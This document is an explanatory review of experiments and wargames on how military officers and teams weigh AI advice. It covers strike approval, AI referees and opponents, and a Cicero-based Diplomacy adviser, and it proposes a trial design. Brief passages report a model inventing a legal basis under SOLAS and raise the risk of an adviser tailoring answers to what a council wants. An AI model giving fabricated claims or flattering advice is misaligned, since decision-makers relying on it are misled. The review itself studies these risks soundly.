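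Horowitz and his co-authors caution that cadets may not represent the rest of the armed forces. Non-commissioned officers, mid- and late-career officers, and members of other services have different training and experience, so they could be more or less prone to automation bias. A survey published by Brookings contradicts the assumption that service members automatically trust AI. It covered senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which future generals and admirals are likely to come. But it measured the officers' attitudes toward working with machines, and they might behave differently when an AI contradicts them in an emergency.

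### Strikes that endanger civilians

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested decisions about whether to approve a strike in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. These decisions require judging whether the military gain justifies the likely deaths, whereas a survey picture of an aircraft has a correct answer and misidentifying it has no consequences. The researchers, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, built a realistic replica of an AI system that armed forces use for targeting.

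*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky doesn't give the size of the difference, and he stresses that a single study has clear limits.

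The comparison between human and AI sources fits the usual definition of algorithm aversion, but it differs from the cadets' results, in which the source made no significant difference. Different stakes could explain this, and the larger gap in strikes with high collateral damage supports this explanation. But the two groups also came from different countries and did different tasks. An officer approving a strike has to rely on whoever supplied the intelligence much more than a cadet who could check a wing against a guide.

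Concerns about gaps in accountability might also lead people to prefer human assessments, according to the University of Haifa's project web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. If a strike kills the wrong people, the officer who approved it can share the blame more easily with a colleague who advised it than with software.

Preferring human advice may be reasonable, because the humans may be more reliable. But the preference doesn't show that participants examined the AI's information carefully. Suppose they approve 60 per cent of proposed strikes when the information comes from a human officer and 50 per cent when it comes from the AI, but only 30 per cent of the proposed strikes are justified. They trust the AI less than the human, but still approve too many strikes on its advice.

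Distrust of the AI made participants more restrained because they were deciding whether to approve a strike the AI had recommended. If the AI advised against a strike, the same distrust could lead to more violence, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes overruled their combat system. An experiment could test this by having both the AI and the human officers sometimes recommend holding fire.

Some reports from the war in Gaza describe much less resistance to AI. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post by a security expert, quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* about Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected combatants. The passage cites reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wonders whether participants in the experiments took more care because researchers were watching.

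*What is Human in Judgment?*, citing later reporting, says that the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the experimental findings may be consistent with what happened in the war. An officer who distrusts the AI may still approve its targets if its confidence meets the level the rules require. Fixing this would mean changing the rules rather than making officers more sceptical.

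People can also reject a larger share of an AI's suggestions and still approve many more strikes. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. Officers who approved 80 per cent of the human-led targets would order 80 strikes a year, but they would order 7,300 if they approved only 40 per cent of the AI's. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that armed forces have enough weapons to strike that many targets. But it shows why scepticism about individual suggestions may do little to limit a war.

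Another reader, who had looked at the paper's tables, commented on Schneier's post that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If approval depends partly on such attitudes, some people who accept an AI's recommendation would have accepted almost any recommendation to strike.

### What explanations change

According to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, "explainable AI" features reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky goes a little further, saying that more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. If each experiment divided about 1,000 people evenly between the two sources, and each person judged one strike, the margin of error on the gap would be about 6 percentage points, so a gap of a few points could remain even if it seemed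 to have disappeared.

The gap could have closed because participants approved more strikes on the AI's information or fewer on the human officer's. Suppose that, without an explanation, they approve 60 per cent of strikes on a human officer's information and 50 per cent on the AI's. If an explanation raises the AI's figure to 60, participants have become more willing to strike on a machine's advice. If extra detail lowers the human officer's figure to 50, they have become more critical of their colleagues.

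According to the second reader, the explanation in the study consisted of three pieces of source data and appeared only in the second experiment. If so, participants weren't randomly assigned to receive it, and other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the change. Randomly assigning the explanation within a single experiment would remove this doubt.

Explanations of AI advice may present the source data or describe how the algorithm works. Source data lets an officer check whether the conclusion follows, while a description of the algorithm might reassure the officer without showing whether the particular recommendation is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which designs that encouraged people to verify an answer independently protected best against automation bias. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced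 trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

Explanations of AI advice should be tested with wrong advice as well as right advice. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 60 to 80 per cent, but also raises acceptance of wrong advice from 20 to 40 per cent. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 disagreements with the human, the number of good decisions rises from 62 to 78. If it is right in only 50, the number is 70 with or without the explanation, which creates as many mistakes as it prevents. An armed force that doesn't know how often its AI is right can't tell whether such an explanation helps.

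A group's decision depends on how its members confer as well as on their individual error rates. Suppose that each of five officers has an 18 per cent chance of accepting a wrong recommendation, close to the public sample's rate in the aircraft task. If they judge independently and then vote, a majority will accept it about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent if they all defer to the first person who speaks.

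## Teams that play with an AI at the table

An officer working alone can read the AI's advice, compare it with their own view, and decide. In a team, someone has to choose what to ask the AI, and someone has to pass on its answer. The other members may hear that answer before or after giving their own views. If they reject it, one of them may have to explain why. Each of these steps can change the decision, even if the AI's answer stays the same.

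No exercise seems to have varied these steps one at a time. Most of the evidence about them comes from what organisers noticed while running games for other purposes.

### Who asks, and who passes on the answer

Before a wargame with an AI agent at the US Army Command and General Staff College, students and faculty received two hours of instruction, including how to write prompts and override the agent's outputs. The US Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* quotes Captain Regina Ebell, one of the students who built the agent: "you don't just ask one question and accept the first answer."

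In the planning exercises that Chapa and Cantu describe, most Marine officers struggled to get anything useful from their language model, and their enthusiasm soon turned into frustration. In a council with the same problem, the member who is best at writing prompts may end up asking all the questions, whatever their rank or expertise.

The people who prepare the model also influence its answers. War on the Rocks describes Hermes, an experimental model that volunteers from the company Scale AI built for a planning exercise with the Marines' School of Advanced Warfighting. They loaded it with military doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. This material suited an exercise about deterring an adversary, but a council asking how to reassure an adversary might still get an answer about deterrence.

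Teams need time to read an AI's advice. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a staff exercise in which one officer used a model to play the higher headquarters. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they rarely exceeded three. At two minutes a page, a 20-page summary takes 40 minutes to read, which is longer than many wargames allow for a whole discussion. In practice, one person would read the document and tell the others what it recommends. If that person leaves out the model's caveats, the team hears firmer advice than the model gave.

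The officer was not an expert in intelligence or fires (artillery and air strikes) but could still produce guidance on both, which the article describes as an advantage. In a council, this could mean that the person reading the AI's answer lacks the expertise to spot its mistakes, while the colleague who has that expertise hears only a summary.

### Before or after the members have spoken

If the AI's answer comes first, its mistakes can become everyone's mistakes. Let n people estimate the same thing, such as the chance that China will board a merchant ship, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If they are equally accurate and have no shared bias, averaging their estimates is worth as much as averaging those of

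n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. Five people with unrelated errors count as five. If they all hear the AI's estimate first and the correlation rises to 0.5, they count as about 1.7. They may still do better than before if the AI's estimate is good, but five people who appear to agree will probably be more confident than they should be. This is one way that the groupthink Chivvis and Kavanagh worry about could arise.

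Members can avoid some of this by writing down their views first. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an Arctic crisis game in which every country's representatives submitted their own priorities and recommendations before the joint discussion. The game had no AI adviser, but the same procedure would work with one and would leave a record of who changed their mind.

A team that leaves the AI until last may never consult it. Chapa and Cantu noticed that students naturally turned to one another to settle questions and debate options, often instead of using the model. The simulated officials in the Taiwan Strait game hardly ever argued, so they are a poor guide to how real teams talk. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed checkpoints at which a team must consider the AI's output, such as when it compares courses of action. A checkpoint could come after members have written down their views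 and before they start to defend them aloud.

This advice comes from one faculty member and one graduate. Marine Corps University, to which the college belongs, has a longer history with AI and wargames. According to *The Next School of War* (Tracy and Jensen, 2026), that history began in 2018 with Project Athena, which used wargame tournaments to collect human decisions that machines could turn into courses of action. Task & Purpose describes later classroom pilots with commercial models and experiments in which students built their own AI co-pilots. Tracy, who is the university's president, and Jensen say it is too early to judge the wider reforms, and they don't report how AI advice changed any team's decisions.

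### Who has to justify an override

In the Arctic game, the alliance acted only by majority consensus. If the players ran out of time, it submitted no joint action, though countries could still act alone. A council with an AI adviser would need a similar rule for the adviser's recommendations. If twelve members were each equally likely to support or oppose a recommendation, they would split six to six about 23 per cent of the time. A tied recommendation would fail if adopting it took a majority, and pass if rejecting it did.

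Players in a tabletop exercise on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) put the burden of proof on the AI. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, which was part of a US State Department-sponsored project at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The players played national security advisers to a country's leader in a crisis involving four fictional states. AI's role in the nuclear forces grew each round, from merging data to supporting decisions to targeting. The players also had to consider rivals with similar systems and attacks on their own systems.

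The players had more confidence in human sources of advice than in machine ones. Some pointed out that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report, but not how much to doubt an algorithm's output. Several warned that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. Wehsener and colleagues leave measuring the gap in confidence to later research. The systems were also hypothetical, so players couldn't learn to trust them by seeing them work, as the participants in Tao's experiment could.

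The AI researchers in the room questioned whether the systems were realistic, while the policymakers couldn't judge that and tended to distrust whatever was hard to understand. Wehsener and colleagues expect that a group of decision-makers with little technical background would have produced very different results, because the researchers knew the right questions to ask.

The researchers also distinguished between treating the same algorithm's output as an idea that people still have to verify and treating it as confirmation of an idea they already have. They found the first use easier to defend. It also leaves members who want to adopt the idea to make the case for it, rather than making those who object explain what the algorithm got wrong.

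Players found CasX, an algorithm for limiting casualties, fairly unproblematic, but were much more divided about DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation. Some were not comfortable using AI systems but were willing to leave them running during a crisis to measure their accuracy. Running the systems without using them may be hard, because people who have seen a warning of high escalation risk cannot easily ignore it when they make decisions.

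The Institute for Security and Technology held another event on the subject in April 2025, with more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. Its *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) contains the four imagined futures they discussed and the questions they had to answer, but no findings. The near misses it mentions, such as AI hallucinations that almost led to nuclear use in Ukraine and Taiwan, are fictional.

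### A language model as referee

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played the whole game without people. It produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors.

In the second phase, the AI helped people play by explaining the rules, assisting with adjudication and interpreting what the players meant to do. It taught the game well but was weak at applying the rules accurately. For the third phase, the organisers gave it the rules in a structured format, and it followed them much more closely.

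A model can write a convincing story and still misapply the game's rules, because each turn may require many small steps. If a turn involves 30 rules and the model applies each one correctly 98 per cent of the time, it will complete only about 55 per cent of turns without a mistake (0.98³⁰). An accuracy of 99.5 per cent would raise this to 86 per cent.

Misinterpreted instructions are especially awkward for a team. If a player asks to cover the northern flank and the model records an order to attack there, the team will plan its next turn around a move it never made. A fluent account of the battle could hide the mistake, so someone has to check the recorded order against what the team intended.

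The centre's news release gives no player numbers or error rates. The cooperative phases ran in order, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The reported results cover rules and procedure, and don't show whether the AI's help led anyone to choose a different strategy. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) knows of very few professional wargames, if any, in which a language model was an independent player, apart from experiments like this one.

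### Fifteen attachés against a simulated Russia

ChatGPT 4.0, by then an old model, made decisions for the adversary, Russia, in the Arctic game, which George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Its instructions gave the most weight to Vladimir Putin's regime and penalised escalation. The human players were fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. They faced a Russian drilling platform anchored under naval escort in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard.

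The allies had 30 minutes to reach a consensus in each of the game's five turns. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. It also ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. The allies split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

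Wolfe concludes that an AI opponent can find issues that divide an alliance and force realistic trade-offs. The institute had no human team playing Russia for comparison, and such a team might have done just as well. Some attachés felt that Russia kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. A team facing an opponent like that can practise making decisions together, but it learns little about which of its actions would work.

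Four outside experts on Russia found the AI too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or used a back channel between leaders. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation and partly to the model's training. In Payne's tournament, where the rules rewarded escalation, the models made nuclear threats in nearly every game. The two games used different models, but the contrast is another reason to think instructions and rules affect how aggressively a model plays.

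Playing the opponent, the AI declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, citing the 1974 SOLAS convention, a treaty on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that SOLAS provides for no such zones. A false legal claim does little harm to the game when it comes from an opponent rather than an adviser, and it may even add realism. Wolfe counts the invented legal framework among the AI's effective moves, because it made the allies debate how to answer it, but counts the wrong citation among its errors.

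If an adviser had made the same claim, it could have led NATO to announce a safety zone with no legal basis. The team might also have been slower to catch it. The attachés had good reason to look for flaws in Russia's case, whereas participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop tended to trust an AI when it supported what they already thought.

### Advice in a game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players lead the powers of Europe just before the First World War. They negotiate freely, then write their moves in secret and reveal them together, so a player can promise support and attack instead. Cicero, an AI whose code Meta has released, plays the game and talks to the other players. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

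Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser. They ran twelve games with 41 players, some experienced and some new to the game. Each game had two to five human players, and Cicero also competed, winning eight of the twelve. At the start of each ten-minute turn, the researchers randomly assigned each person to receive suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

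| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These figures may make players look more dismissive than they were. The adviser updated its suggestions whenever a player sent a message, so someone who saw seven versions in one turn and accepted the last could count as having accepted only one in seven. Players also reworded many suggested messages instead of copying them.

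Playing without advice lowered players' scores by about 0.05 supply centres (the game's points) per turn, or roughly one over the 18 turns that fit into three hours. Players gained most when they had both kinds of advice. Suggested messages alone were associated with slightly worse results.

Gu and colleagues report that novices benefited noticeably. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more supply centres than they started with. Normally three or four of the seven players are eliminated. The sample is small, though, and with one novice per game and an even chance of elimination, at most one of the five would be eliminated about 19 per cent of the time. Complete beginners would probably have a less than even chance of surviving, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

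At the start of a turn, the novices' moves matched 80 per cent of the adviser's on average, and the match fell by 10 per cent by the end. Gu and colleagues take the fall as a sign that novices didn't follow the advice blindly, but talking to the other players may also have changed their plans. Some of the initial agreement may have come from the AI following the player, because the adviser took account of the moves and messages a player had already entered. A council's adviser could also follow the council in this way if it tailors its answers to what the council seems to want.

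Diplomacy resembles a crisis in that players have little time, can't be sure whom to trust, and have to act before they know what the others will do. But the rules are fixed, the aim is to conquer territory, and everybody can see who is winning. Cicero could also learn from records of earlier games, but a model advising on nuclear war would have no such records. Cicero's opponents included other copies of itself, which may have made its advice unusually good. The players had a $70 gift card and a bonus of up to $29 at stake.

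Officials in a crisis would also know far more about their work than the novices knew about Diplomacy. The veterans are a closer comparison, and they accepted about one move suggestion in sixteen. They found some of the advice short-sighted, especially about allies. When a player wanted an alliance with another power, the adviser sometimes recommended moves that power would consider hostile. Every player also decided alone, so nobody had to persuade colleagues to accept or reject its suggestions.

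### The trial nobody seems to have run

No one seems to have published a randomised trial in which expert teams handle the same crisis with and without a live language model as adviser. Several studies include parts of this design.

| Study | Experienced players | Live AI adviser | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jaffer and Jones | Yes | No | No |
| Chapa and Cantu | Yes | Yes | No |
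| Gu and colleagues | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Wolfe | Yes | No | No |

The players in the game that Jaffer and Jones describe could only guess how an AI adviser would have helped them. Players in the Diplomacy study did receive AI advice, but as individuals and in a board game. The games that Rautenbach proposes would come close to testing AI advice on teams in a crisis simulation, and League and Dawson want researchers to study how far teams of people and AI adopt the AI's answers. Cost is one obstacle, and League and Dawson add that the many variables in human games are difficult to control.

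A trial could start with every team playing one move unaided. Researchers would then randomly assign the teams to three groups for the second move. The first would continue without an adviser, the second would question a language model, and the third would question a human adviser who secretly passed on the same model's answers. The wording would vary because the model responds to each team's own questions, but both advised groups would get the same kind of advice. The researchers would have to delay the model's answers to the second group to match the human adviser's pace, and tell the third group about the deception afterwards.

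The trial should also include a mistake somebody at the table could catch, such as the false claim about SOLAS. Every team with an adviser would receive it at the same point. Other teams could receive a correct but unwelcome warning at that point, to see whether they reject good advice as readily as bad. Researchers could randomly choose who types the questions and who reads out the answers, and have half the advised teams write down their views before consulting the adviser.

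Private questionnaires would separate the effect of the advice from that of the discussion. If members favoured an action of severity 4.0 on average before the advice, 5.0 after reading it and 4.4 after discussing it, discussion would have removed more than half of the increase. An experiment with individuals would show only the increase. Researchers would still have to check whether discussion also lowers severity in teams without an adviser.

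Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in severity would take about 63 teams per group, as in the proposed experiment on breadth. Three groups of five-person teams would need about 945 players, and recruiting them at the pace of Schneider's earlier series would take five years. The unaided first move reduces the number of teams needed, because researchers can adjust for each team's initial aggressiveness. If severity in the two moves has a correlation of 0.6, the number falls by 36 per cent (0.6²), to about 40 teams per group, or 120 in all, close to the 115 in Schneider's series. Comparing different ways of using the adviser would take more teams for the same precision.

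The researchers would also have to keep the same version of the model throughout, as League and Dawson recommend for their own experiments. After three years, the model would be badly out of date. But the scenario, the planted mistake and the questionnaires would still work with a newer model, and 25 teams per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations.
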